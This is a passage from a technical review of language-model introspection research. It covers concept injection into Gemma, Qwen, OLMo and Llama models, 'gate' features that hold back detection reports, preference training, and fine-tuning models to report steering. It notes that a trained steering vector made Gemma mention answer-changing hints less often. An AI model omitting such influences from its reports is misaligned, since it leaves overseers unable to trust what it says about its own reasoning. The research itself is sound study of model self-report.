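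In a control from the same study, the researchers kept the injection but asked for "the first single word that comes to your mind", without mentioning injected thoughts. If steering alone supplied the name, the models should give it about as often as when asked about an injected thought. Gemma gave the concept in only 3.3% of trials, about a tenth of its rate when asked about an injected thought. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the concept more often when asked for any word (8.7%) than when asked about a thought (3.3%), as did the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (10.7% and 6.0%).

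For the two Qwen models, this supports Lederman and Mahowald, because asking about an injection gave the models no access to the concept beyond the effect of steering itself. Gemma's results are harder to explain this way. The toy model is still a reason for some caution, because the two questions may give the concept words different starting probabilities, in which case the same boost would produce different rates. An equivalent control for the numbered list would ask Qwen to pick any option, without mentioning an injection. If Qwen chose the injected concept just as often, its answers on the list would look like ordinary priming.

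## Why the report is held back in Gemma 3 27B

Gemma 3 27B named injected concepts much better than the Qwen models in the image test. Researchers have also traced how an injection leads to an answer more closely in Gemma than in any other model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a group of internal features that make Gemma more likely to answer "no" unless an injection suppresses them. When the suppression is too weak, Gemma denies the injection, even if it could have named the concept.

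### Four rates

Macar and colleagues used 500 concepts, including Lindsey's 50, with 100 injected trials for each. In most experiments they injected at layer 37 of 62 with strength 4. They report four rates:

- Detection rate, P(detect | injection): how often Gemma coherently claims to notice an injected thought when there is one.
- False positive rate, P(detect | no injection): how often it makes the same claim when there is none.
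- Introspection rate, P(detect and identify | injection): how often it claims a detection and also names the right concept.
- Forced identification rate, P(identify | prefill and injection): how often it names the right concept after the forced opening "Yes, I detect an injected thought".

Forced identification measures Gemma's ability to name a concept separately from its willingness to report one. In the main causal tests, on 100 randomly chosen concepts, Gemma detected 39.5% of injections but named 57.7% of the concepts after the forced opening. At most 39.5 of those 57.7 points can come from trials on which it would have claimed a detection anyway, so on at least 18% of trials Gemma could name a concept whose injection it would otherwise have missed or denied. But concept leakage could produce some of these names if the vector stays active during the reply.

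Detection varied widely between concepts. Gemma detected 55 of the 500 at least 90% of the time and 63 never. It detected "garlic" on every trial but never "mirrors" or "pillows". After an injection of "irony", Gemma answered that it noticed nothing and then compared itself to "a character in a philosophical joke". Concept vector length explains little of this variation, since longer vectors were, if anything, slightly harder to detect.

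### From the injection to the answer

Besides attention, each layer contains an MLP, a small network that processes every token position separately and adds its result to the residual stream. To find which layers matter for detection, the researchers took injected runs and replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that clearly raised detection when they copied its output from an injected run into a normal one. Replacing whole attention layers made little difference.

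The detection rates in these layer-by-layer tests are estimates based on the probability of each first token, weighted by how often replies starting with that token had claimed a detection. The estimates depend on the assumption that replacing an MLP doesn't change how a reply continues after a given first token.

To look inside the MLPs, they used transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate an MLP with a large number of simpler features. Each feature responds to a fairly specific pattern and adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream. In terms of these features, the injection affects the answer in four steps:

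1. The researchers add the concept vector at layer 37.
2. From layer 38 onwards, many features become more active. The paper calls them evidence carriers. Some are specific to a topic, such as geology for "granite", while others normally respond to interjections or informal transitions.
3. The evidence carriers push down the activity of "gate" features, which are found in layers 45 to 61.
4. The gates are most active without an injection, and they favour "no". As their activity falls, "no" loses support and Gemma may claim a detection.

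The researchers found the gates by calculating how much each feature adds directly to the yes/no logit difference:

contribution = activity × (feature direction · [u(yes) − u(no)])

Here u(yes) and u(no) are the directions that the unembedding uses to score the two words. The 200 features with the most negative contributions became the gate candidates. The strongest is in layer 45. In ordinary text, it activates just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no".

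The activity of a gate falls whether the researchers add a concept vector or subtract it. A single feature can't produce this pattern from the vector alone, because it computes a weighted sum and outputs zero below a threshold. If a push in one direction lowers the sum, the opposite push raises it. Two earlier features can solve the problem. Let x be the injection along one direction, and let the two carriers be

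a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x)

A gate that both of them suppress then has the activity

g = max(0, 1 − a − b) = max(0, 1 − |x|)

It is fully active when x is 0 and becomes less active as x moves away from 0 in either direction. Covering every direction in which a concept might lie would take many carriers, and the researchers count hundreds of thousands.

### Switching the gates back on

In the paper's tests, "ablating" a feature means resetting it to its level without an injection. For a gate, that level is high, so ablating it switches it back on. Because gates promote "no", ablating them lowers detection.

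| Features reset to their uninjected level | Detection | Forced identification |
|---|---|---|
| Gates (up to 200) | 39.5% → 10.1% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| Evidence carriers (441,000) | 38.6% → 13.8% | 57.7% → 38.3% |

The gates affect detection much more than naming, even allowing for the different starting points. Resetting the gates lowers the log-odds of detection by about 1.8 and those of correct naming by about 0.5. Resetting the carriers lowers them by 1.4 and 0.8, so the carriers apparently hold more of the information about which concept was injected.

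The researchers also did the reverse, copying the low gate activity of injected runs into runs without an injection. Gemma then falsely reported an injected concept on up to 25.1% of trials. Copying the activity of all the evidence carriers produced false reports on only about 10.5%.

The gate test is partly circular. The researchers selected these features because they favour "no", so switching them back on was always likely to produce more "no" answers. The 200 features that most favour "yes", chosen with the same formula, provide a useful comparison. Resetting them made no meaningful difference to detection, and copying them into normal runs produced almost no claims. An injection in Gemma therefore seems to work mainly by removing support for "no".

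Separate evidence supports the link between carriers and gates. When the researchers reset all the carriers of the strongest gate, its activity roughly doubled for six example concepts. Resetting features weakly linked to the gate had little effect. The result held both for "trees", which Gemma detected 97% of the time, and for "monuments", which it never detected. "Monuments" suppressed the gate less, which may be why Gemma missed it. But the correlation between this gate's activity and detection is only −0.23, so no single gate explains much of the difference between concepts.

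Because the gates respond to "no" in many kinds of text, an injection might weaken "no" as an answer to any question. Macar and colleagues argue against the explanation that injection simply pushes Gemma towards "yes". They subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the difference in both directions. Among pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of cases, compared with 3.2% among poorly detected pairs. A fixed "yes" direction can't explain this, since reversing the vector would reverse the push. A general loss of confidence could still explain it, because a disturbance in either direction might cause one.

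*Did I See It or Think It?* tested this more directly by injecting concepts into the same model at the same layer and asking 100 unrelated factual questions whose answer is "no". Gemma never switched to "yes". The test used written answers, so it could have missed a moderate shift in the logits. Measuring the gates during such questions would show whether the injection suppresses them then too.

### Why detection and naming peak at different layers

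Gemma's detection rate is highest for injections in the middle layers, while forced identification keeps rising towards the late ones. The circuit suggests that detection peaks earlier because it takes several steps. An injection at layer 37 leaves eight layers before the strongest gate, while an injection at layer 50 comes too late to affect that gate. Naming the concept seems to need less processing, and fewer layers remain to overwrite a vector injected near the output.

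A score that requires both detection and naming will therefore tend to be highest somewhere in between. This may help explain why Lindsey's results for Claude peaked so sharply at one depth. For Gemma, the combined rate is highest at layer 37. *Did I See It or Think It?*, which scales its injections differently and shows the model an image, also found a peak at that layer. Correct reports rose from none with injection at layer 21 to 16% by layer 29 and 38% at layer 37.

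Gemma detects an injected concept and names it through largely separate mechanisms, which fits the wrong "apple" answers in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, where detection succeeded and naming failed. The mechanisms are not completely separate, since detection and naming are correlated across concepts when the injection is in the middle-to-late layers. Gemma also names the right concept in 66.1% of its detections for the concepts it detects best, compared with 46.9% for those it rarely detects.

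*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found a similar division in three smaller models, which had to say which of ten tokens had received an injection. In each model, a group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports any position, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer affect which position it reports. The researchers combined the outputs of the 32 heads from an injection at one position with router outputs from an injection at a second position. The models named the second position on 38% to 40% of trials and the first on 3% to 5%.

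The study criticises the Gemma work for relying on transcoders, which may not match the model's real computation, and on another model to grade the replies. It avoids both problems by working with the model's own attention heads and reading the answer from the first-token logits. Its results also seem to conflict with the finding that attention matters little in Gemma, but the tasks differ. A task about position has to depend on attention, because only attention can carry information from one of ten earlier positions to the final token. The Gemma tests also replaced one attention layer at a time, which could miss a group of heads spread over several layers.

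### Which stage of training creates the ability

Gemma's base model showed no ability to detect injections at strengths up to 4, so the gates don't simply hide an ability that was there from the start. The base model claimed a detection on 42.3% of trials without an injection and on 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with one. Its sensitivity, d′, is about zero, so changing its threshold for claiming a detection wouldn't help it distinguish the two kinds of trial. The chat model detected about 38% of injections with no false positives. Even if its true false positive rate were 1%, d′ would be about 2. The strongest gate also responds much less to injections in the base model than in the chat model.

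To find the stage responsible, the researchers turned to OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a version after each stage of training. After pretraining comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Preference optimisation then uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

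loss = −log σ(β [Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)])

Here σ is the logistic function, and Δ is the log-probability of a reply under the model being trained minus its log-probability under a frozen copy. The loss falls as Δ for the chosen reply rises relative to Δ for the rejected one, and β controls how far the model can move from the copy.

The base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo often reported detecting an injected concept, but they did so about as often on normal trials as on injected ones. The DPO version was the first with almost no false positives and a moderate detection rate. The researchers then trained their own versions on 5,000 preference pairs, starting from the fine-tuned model unless the table lists a different one.

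| Version of OLMo | Detection rate minus false positive rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Official, after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Official, after DPO | +9.8 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
| More supervised training, on the chosen replies | −13.5 |
| DPO with chosen and rejected assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with chosen and rejected swapped | −21.8 |

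Imitating the chosen replies did not help, so the comparison between better and worse replies seems essential. The subject of the replies mattered much less. Pairs about mathematics alone gave +7.8 and multilingual pairs alone +14.9, so OLMo apparently didn't need examples about its own internal states. The negative scores may partly reflect the grading, which counts an incoherent reply as "no". If a model often claims a detection even without an injection, an injection that garbles its replies will reduce the number of claims.

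These effects are modest. After the researchers' own DPO training, OLMo reported a detection and named the right concept on only 7.0% of trials, and raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 removed the effect. Their DPO training of Gemma's base model gave +4.6 at best, compared with +38.2 for Google's released chat model. Preference optimisation can produce the ability, but most of it in Gemma must come from something else in Google's training.

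In the LessWrong discussion of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, one commenter suggested that preference training adds a path from the model's existing representations to its reports. This fits the finding that, under the forced opening, even base models name more concepts as the injection gets stronger. The concept can reach the base model's output, but it doesn't affect whether the model answers "yes" or "no".

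### Raising detection with one constant vector

If the gates hold reports back, a small change might release them. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to the output of one MLP on every trial, with or without an injection, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They trained the vector on 400 concepts, using a "yes" that named the concept as the target reply for trials with an injection and a plain denial for the rest.

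A vector at layer 29 raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and the introspection rate by 54.7 points on 100 concepts not used in training, with no false positives. A gain of 74.7 points requires a starting detection rate of 25.3% or less, so this test must have been harder than the standard setting.

The vector is the same on every trial, so it can't carry information about whether there was an injection or which concept was injected. That information has to come from Gemma's response to the injection. The vector could produce a gain of this size by lowering the threshold for answering yes. Suppose the yes/no logit difference were −10 without an injection and −2 with one. Adding 4 to both would raise detection from 12% to 88%, while false positives would rise only from 0.005% to 0.25%, a rise that a normal test would probably miss.

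The logit lens shows a "yes" direction in the trained vector in layers 33 to 36, and the vector suppresses the strongest gate. Both findings support this explanation. But forced identification also rose, by 21.9 points. A lower threshold can't explain that gain, because the forced opening already settles whether Gemma claims a detection. The training replies always named the concept right after the claim, so the vector may have made Gemma better at continuing in that format.

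Weakening the model's refusal behaviour also raises detection substantially, with a modest rise in false positives. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* reports a similar gap between what a model represents internally and what it reports. An injected pain state could still be decoded where the model forms its answer, and training could make the model name it without error, but by default the model almost never reported the state.

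The trained vector did not improve Gemma's self-knowledge in general. In one test, Gemma had to distinguish replies it had written from replies the researchers had inserted. With the vector, it recognised 16.1% of the inserted replies instead of 36.3%, while its false alarms fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguished the two kinds of reply, fell from about 1.24 to 0.88, and its threshold for calling a reply inserted rose. Gemma also became less likely to mention hints that had changed its answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it mentioned them in 19.4% of cases instead of 44.6%. Its replies became much shorter in both tests, perhaps because the training replies were short and assertive.

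### What this suggests about Qwen

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three reasons why the signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B falls in the last layers:

- Post-training: human feedback or safety training may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities.
- Pretraining: claims of introspection by an AI may be rare in ordinary text, which would make them unlikely continuations.
- Unfamiliar questions: the model may answer "no" by default when a question is unlike anything in its training.

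The Gemma evidence favours post-training as the reason the report is held back. The base model claimed a detection on 42.3% of the trials without an injection, which would not be expected if pretraining alone made such claims unlikely. This result also counts against unfamiliarity with the question as a sufficient explanation, since the question should be at least as unfamiliar to the base model.

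More evidence comes from *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026), which traced how small Pythia and OLMo 2 models learned to deny having minds. The standard wording of the denial was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues used for fine-tuning. Preference optimisation then suppressed the models' remaining claims to have minds. The largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters, and the study covers statements about consciousness and identity, not injected concepts.

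Macar and colleagues tested the role of denial in larger models by training five chat models to prefer replies that claim some functional counterpart to human inner states. At injection strength 2, all five became better at telling injected trials from normal ones. Training them to sound more tentative did not help, so the content of the denial seems to matter more than its style.

Post-training and unfamiliarity could still combine to hold back the report. OLMo learned to discriminate when trained on preference pairs about almost any subject, so it may have learned a general caution about unsupported claims. Such caution would be most visible in answers to strange questions.

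None of this has been tested directly in Qwen. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call the Gemma circuit a plausible counterpart to what they saw in Qwen, but they have not looked for the same features there. The depths match only partly. Gemma's strongest gate is about 73% of the way through the network, close to where Qwen's signal first appears (around 75%). Qwen's signal declines in the last two or three layers, so only Gemma's latest gates could correspond to that decline. Gates that favour "no" also wouldn't explain why Qwen's information about the concept list drops.

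The most direct test they propose is to run the same protocol on base and chat versions of a model. If the signal fell only in the chat version, post-training would be the likely cause. But the base version might, like Gemma's, show no difference between injected and normal trials at any layer. It would then have no signal to suppress, so the comparison couldn't show where the suppression comes from.

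## Training small models to report the injection

A model that denies an injection may lack the information, or may have it and not report it. One way to investigate is to train the model to report injections and test it on concepts that were not in the training data. Lindsey suggested such training in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, because a little of it might remove differences between models that come from quirks of post-training.

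### From one model to seven

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) report the largest test of this kind in *Steering Awareness*. The project began with one chat model, DeepSeek 7B, which gave correct reports on 0.4% of injected trials before training. After training, it gave correct reports on 85% of injected trials for concepts that were not in the training data, such as "tornado" and "octopus", with no false positives in 60 controls.

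The later version covers seven models and 500 training concepts. The researchers make the vectors as Lindsey did, with 152 everyday words as the baseline, and inject them about two thirds of the way through the network. They inject them only at the last token of the prompt, so the vector is active when the model produces its first word but not afterwards.

Half of the training examples pair a concept vector with a reply such as "I detect an injected thought about [concept]." In another quarter, the prompt suggests the wrong concept. The rest contain random noise of the same length or no vector. Training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them. Training on the 6,828 examples, mixed with an equal number of ordinary instructions, takes about four hours on one GPU.

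The test used 121 new concepts, including words in 13 languages and technical formats such as chess notation.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Correct concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
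| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No trained model gave a false positive in this test. With 125 control trials per model, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4%. In a separate test of Gemma 2 9B, the false positive rate was 4% to 6%.

The lower scores are hard to interpret because DeepSeek 7B did much better in the first version of the project, and Llama 3 8B reached 88% in a separate test at nearly the same depth. A failure to learn the task is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the same point about linear probes, where a negative result shows only that the probe could not detect the property at that place.

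Injection strength matters a great deal. Gemma 2 9B detected almost nothing at strength 0.5, 56% of injections at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. Fonseca Rivera and Africa expected a steep rise from a simple statistical model, in which the best possible detector has a sensitivity of

d′ = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here Σ describes how activations normally vary between prompts. A vector is easy to detect if it is long compared with the normal variation in its direction, and doubling α doubles d′. If the threshold allowed 1% false positives, detecting 56% of injections at strength 1 would imply a d′ of about 2.5. The formula would then predict 14% detection at strength 0.5 and 99.6% at strength 2. The measured rise is roughly similar, but almost any detector with a threshold would produce such a rise.

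### Which vectors a trained model detects

All the training vectors came from one method, so Fonseca Rivera and Africa also tested Gemma 2 9B on vectors from other methods, scaled to the same length. The model detected 89% to 96% of those that pointed in nearly the same direction as the original vectors (cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more). It detected only 1% to 9% of vectors from principal component analysis and two related methods, which had similarities below 0.3. The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect a certain family of directions, not anomalies in general.

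The training may have caused this, because it taught the model to answer "no" to random noise. The undetected vectors may also not represent the concept well. The main variation among 17 prompts about bread, for example, may reflect the wording of the prompts more than bread. It would help to know whether these vectors make the model talk about the concept.

Held-out concepts have a weakness of their own. If μ(C) is the average activation over all concepts and μ(B) the average over the baseline words, each vector splits into two parts:

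v(c) = [h(c) − μ(C)] + [μ(C) − μ(B)]

The second part is the same for every concept, including those held out. A model could learn to detect that direction and score well on new concepts without responding to anything specific to them. This is a real possibility because the baseline words are mostly household objects, while the concepts include emotions, verbs and foreign words.

Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman largely avoid this problem in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*. They drew similar nouns from one database and split them at random into baseline and concept words, which should make the shared part small. After training, Gemma 3 27B detected every injection of a held-out concept, with no false positives, and named 84.6% of the concepts. They injected only during the prompt, at strength 1. But their training data contained no random vectors, so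 the model may have learned to report any disturbance.

### Rotation towards a shared direction

To see how a trained model turns different vectors into the same answer, Fonseca Rivera and Africa compared Gemma 2 9B's activations with and without an injection:

Δ(ℓ) = h(ℓ, injected) − h(ℓ, clean)

The detection direction is this difference averaged over the training concepts at the final layer. For 18 held-out concepts, the cosine similarity between Δ and this direction rose steadily, from about 0.2 at the injection layer to 0.75 at the final layer. The later layers rotate different concepts towards a common direction, which the model then turns into a report. Switching off the five most important attention heads in any one layer changed detection by less than 3%, so detection seems to depend on many parts of the network.

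A single linear map plus a constant predicted the final difference from the injected vector with a similarity of 0.85. When the researchers added the predicted difference at the final layer, their measure of the probability of a detection report was 0.503, almost the same as after a normal injection (0.502). Adding the original vector at the same layer gave only 0.326. The gaps between these values are modest, since the measure was about 0.35 without injection.

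It is unclear how much of the final difference is common to all concepts. Predicting the same difference for every concept gave a similarity of only 0.31 with the true differences. But the best such prediction is the average difference, which is also how the researchers define the shared detection direction, so its similarity should have been close to 0.75.

The untrained model rotates the vectors in a similarly predictable way, but towards a different direction. Adding that direction to the trained model does not trigger a report. Fonseca Rivera and Africa infer that training redirected an existing process instead of building a new one. The untrained model's predictable rotation is reasonable evidence that information about the concept reached the last layer before training, but not that the model used it, because an injected vector stays in the residual stream unless later layers remove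 it.

### Introspection Fine-Tuning

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, published in July 2026, Hahami and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They avoided yes/no questions because injection made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer "yes" in general. The shift towards "yes" on detection questions minus the shift on factual control questions was −0.006 ± 0.033 logits. In an appendix, they treat this difference as the shift on the control questions alone and conclude that "yes" reflects real sensitivity to the injection. The main text is more convincing because it compares the two shifts in each setting and finds them equal.

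They instead used the two tasks from their earlier paper. In localization, the model has to find the injected sentence among ten (chance is 10%). In strength comparison, it has to pick the more strongly injected of two (chance is 50%).

They trained only on localization, with up to three rounds of 1,000 examples. Each example injects a concept into a random sentence, at a random layer and strength, and trains the model to give that sentence's number. The reply already begins "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so the model doesn't learn when to claim a detection. The table shows averages over many layers and strengths for concepts outside the training set.

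| Model | Localization before | Localization after | Strength comparison before | Strength comparison after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |

The two larger models already reached 100% on localization at their best settings before training, so training mainly made them succeed at more settings. (A separate sweep in the same paper gives lower peaks of about 65% and 88%.) Only the 1B model shows a new ability, as its best result rose from 15.4% to 100%. The larger models may have gained less because training covered only layers 0 to 15, which is all of the 1B model but half of the 8B model, and the test included later layers.

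Hahami and colleagues say that the training also transfers to strength comparison. Their main result is that the 1B model's score rose from 30.2% to 52.2% in a variant that also trained it to name the concept. But a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, so the final score is hardly better than guessing and the starting score is oddly low. Some trained 8B models scored exactly 10.0%, which suggests that the scoring may have counted numbers other than 1 and 2 as errors. If so, part of the gain could come from learning to choose one of the two. The score in the best setting rose from 49.9% to 100%, which is stronger evidence of transfer.

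The 1B model's localization score rose to only 14.9% after training on random vectors and to 28.2% after training on concepts at layer 3 alone. So what the model learned depended on the kind of vector and the layer, much as the detector in Gemma 2 9B depended on the direction.

### From trainability to prior knowledge

In all these studies, the researchers put the information into the model, so it was present at the injection layer. It is unclear whether the later layers could use it before training changed them. In Xu and colleagues' terms, an untrained model is one fixed rule for turning activations into an answer, while fine-tuning searches a large family of rules for one that works. Success shows that training can find such a rule, but the untrained model may not have been following anything like it.

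Probes raise the same problem, because a probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe is selective if it predicts the real labels well and the random ones badly. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that non-linear probes tend to be less selective than linear ones. A fine-tuned language model is much more flexible than either kind of probe. Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe extracts. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that a probe could extract a property with high accuracy even when the model's task did not require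 that property.

The best argument that a model had information about the injected concept before training is that trained models can name concepts they never saw in training. If the 500 training examples don't include "tornado", a model that names it must rely on a link between the vector and the word that existed before training. This link is unsurprising, since the vector comes from the model's own processing of the word. It shows that the model could interpret the vector, but not that it could recognise the vector as an injection.

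Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman's results suggest that training does more than remove a general reluctance to report. When they trained Gemma only to detect injections, it named 2.6% of the concepts, up from 0% before training. If that reluctance had been the only obstacle, naming should have improved along with detection.

Before training, the model unexpectedly claimed a detection more often on normal trials (75.4%) than on injected ones (37.2%) when instructed to answer briefly. Its answers were worse than guessing, but they carried roughly 0.11 bits of information about whether there was an injection, so an observer who reversed them would have done better than chance. Some information was already reaching the output, though the model was not using it correctly.

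The trained models don't seem to use information about the injection for much besides reporting it. Learning to report an injection did not help them resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points more often than the untrained ones, partly because the untrained models produced more garbled text under strong steering.

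### Controls that would help

Training a different model on the same vectors shows how well one model can learn to decode another's internal states. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe internal features of Llama 3.1 8B. On features held out from training, Llama itself scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, while an untrained Llama scored 40.1. Qwen can't have had prior knowledge of Llama's internal states, so most of this success doesn't require such knowledge. The gap between Llama and Qwen was larger for complete activations, where they scored 49.7 and 21.1 on a different scale. But some of Llama's advantage may come from sharing the format of the vectors. A larger Llama model improved from 63.9 to 74.1 on the held-out features when the researchers first trained a translation between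 its format and the 8B model's.

A control task for injection training could apply the same random rotation to every concept vector. This would preserve the vectors' lengths and the angles between them but remove their meaning for the model. If a model trained on the rotated vectors could still name held-out concepts, it would have learned how to map vectors to names from the training examples. If it could detect the rotated vectors but not name them, naming would depend on the vectors' original meaning for the model, but detection would not.

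Testing on vectors made by a held-out method is useful if those vectors still steer the model towards the concept but point in a substantially different direction from the training vectors. Holding out injection layers would also help, since Llama 1B learned much less from training at one layer.

The size of the training change also matters. At full strength, the LoRA correction reduced Gemma 2 9B's score on a school maths test from 82.8% to 13.0%, so it did much more than allow a report that had been suppressed. At half strength, the model still detected 43% of injections and scored 78.1% on the maths test. The constant vector in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* is a much smaller change.

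Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman found that smaller LoRA corrections made the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions during an injection more often than larger ones did, so they chose a larger one. Even very light training can therefore teach a model to say "yes" regardless of the question, and the trained model should be tested with control questions. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the rise in P(yes) that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got by adding a document to Qwen's prompt is more direct evidence of what a model can use without such training.

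## Whether the model knows about the injection or only that something is odd

On injected trials, but not on control trials, somebody has altered the model's activations and the model's state is unusual. A model could therefore get every trial of Lindsey's test right by responding either to the tampering or just to the unusual state.

### Pushing the model with text instead

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel separate these possibilities with a third kind of trial, which they call the "gaslight" condition. They leave the activations alone and add text that pushes the model towards a concept, such as "You are obsessed with sushi." This may well put the model in an unusual state without an injection. The model should respond differently to these trials and injected ones if it recognises injections, but not if it only registers that something is odd.

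The researchers used 32 concepts, from "sushi" to "vagueness", and two versions of the prompt. The two-way version mentions only injections and controls, and the model starts its reply with one of two numbers. The three-way version explains that a third of the trials contain an injected thought, a third contain a manipulated prompt and a third contain neither. The model answers 1, 2 or 3 and names the concept if it reports either kind of interference. Each version comes as a plain instruction and as a short conversation like Lindsey's.

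When choosing between two answers, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B distinguished injected trials from controls better than chance, although Gemma did so only in the conversational format. The Qwen models did not reproduce Lindsey's result. Four open-weight models often classified gaslight trials as injections, even when the prompt offered "prompt manipulation" as an answer. In the conversational format, Llama-3.1-70B also made the opposite mistake, choosing "thought injection" and "prompt manipulation" about equally often on injected trials. Some models simply seemed to prefer one of the three answer numbers.

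Overall accuracy would be a poor measure here. A model that detected oddness perfectly but could only guess whether it came from an injection or a prompt would be right on all the controls and half of the other trials, or 67% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Its answers would also carry 0.92 of the possible 1.58 bits about the kind of trial. The relevant measure is how the model divides its answers between injection and prompt.

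The test has its own weakness, because the model can read the gaslight text. A model could notice that something is odd, look for sentences in the prompt that push a concept, and answer "injection" if it found none. It would then get all three kinds of trial right without being able to detect injections specifically. For the same reason, a model that fails the test has partly failed to use the text in its prompt. It may also have interpreted the question loosely, since a prompt that demands constant thinking about sushi does, in an ordinary sense, put a thought in the model's mind. An early version of the paper adds that, for any given injection, some text could probably produce nearly the same internal state, so it is unclear whether a model could always distinguish the two.

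Counting answers can also obscure a difference that is visible in the logits. Suppose a model favours "1" over "2" by 3 logits on injected trials and by 1 logit on gaslight trials, a difference of 2 logits. Sampling at temperature 1 would give "1" on 95% of injected trials and 73% of gaslight trials, which looks like widespread confusion, and greedy decoding would give "1" every time. To make sure that such a difference came from the activations, an experimenter could include the same gaslight text on every trial and inject a concept on only half of them.

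### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense, privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access requires the report to depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. Second-order computation requires the report to come from a representation about the model's own representations, such as one that means "my normal state was manipulated".

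An experiment by Ji-An and colleagues shows how a test can fail the first condition. They divided short moral scenarios into two groups according to Llama-3.1-8B's own activations, and the model learned from examples to predict each scenario's group. The model could have done this without reading its internal state, because Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier trained on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, predicted one set of these groups as well as the model did or better. When they defined new groups unrelated to the scenarios' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the larger group.

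Concept injection meets the first condition by design. The experimenter decides whether to inject, and the text is the same either way, so

I(text; injection) = 0

and an answer that beats chance must draw on the activations. This holds exactly when the experimenter reads a single token after a fixed conversation, as in the Qwen experiment. In a long reply under steering, the words the model has already written may reveal the concept, and later words no longer need privileged access to name it.

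The early version of the paper requires labels that share little information with the text but a lot with the internal states. In tests without an injection, this is impossible if taken literally, because an unmodified model computes its states from the text, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power could derive the labels from it. The requirement makes sense only for usable information, meaning what a reader with limited resources can extract.

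The second condition is much harder to meet. Every layer of a language model works on hidden states, and nobody concludes that a model introspects because it can classify the sentiment of a review. Singh and colleagues illustrate the gap with a rule that could be written as

if ‖h‖ > τ, answer "my activations were altered"

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation vector and τ a fixed threshold. If injections lengthen the vector, this rule detects them reliably and has privileged access. But it works like a bimetallic strip, which bends with temperature without containing any description of temperature. The contrast they draw is with reflection in programming, where a program can obtain a description of its own values and act on that description as well as on the values.

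Evidence from two models counts against the rule that a model detects an injection by the vector's length. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, random vectors as long as the concept vectors hardly changed P(yes), and in Gemma 3 27B, concepts with longer vectors were slightly harder to detect. But detecting some subtler property would be just as first-order, so ruling out the length rule does little to establish self-monitoring.

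An appendix to the paper lists what would count as better evidence:

- The signal should generalise as its supposed meaning implies. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality.
- Other parts of the model should use it, for instance to express less confidence or correct an error.
- Experimenters should be able to separate the meaning from the cue. If the cue is vector length, they could test long activations without an injection and injections that leave the length unchanged.

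Existing results do poorly by these standards. The trained detector in Gemma 2 9B responded to one family of directions and missed others, and models trained to report steering became no better at resisting it.

### Correct reports by another route

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe a problem that arises even for a modest notion of introspection. To show that a report depends on an internal state, researchers change the state and see whether the report changes with it. They hope for a chain of causes:

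intervention → internal state → report

An intervention may affect the model's report directly, so that the report is correct without depending on the internal state it describes. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing, and it is a failure of what Lindsey calls grounding. For example, fine-tuning may make a model seek risks and also teach it to say "I am risk-seeking". If the preference for risk then disappeared, the model would still say it.

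The distinction is less clear for an injection than for fine-tuning, because the added vector is itself a change in the internal state, so every effect passes through altered activations in some sense. A bypass therefore has to mean that the injection affects the report without passing through the particular state the report describes, such as having a thought about bread. How likely a bypass is depends on how the experimenter reads the answer.

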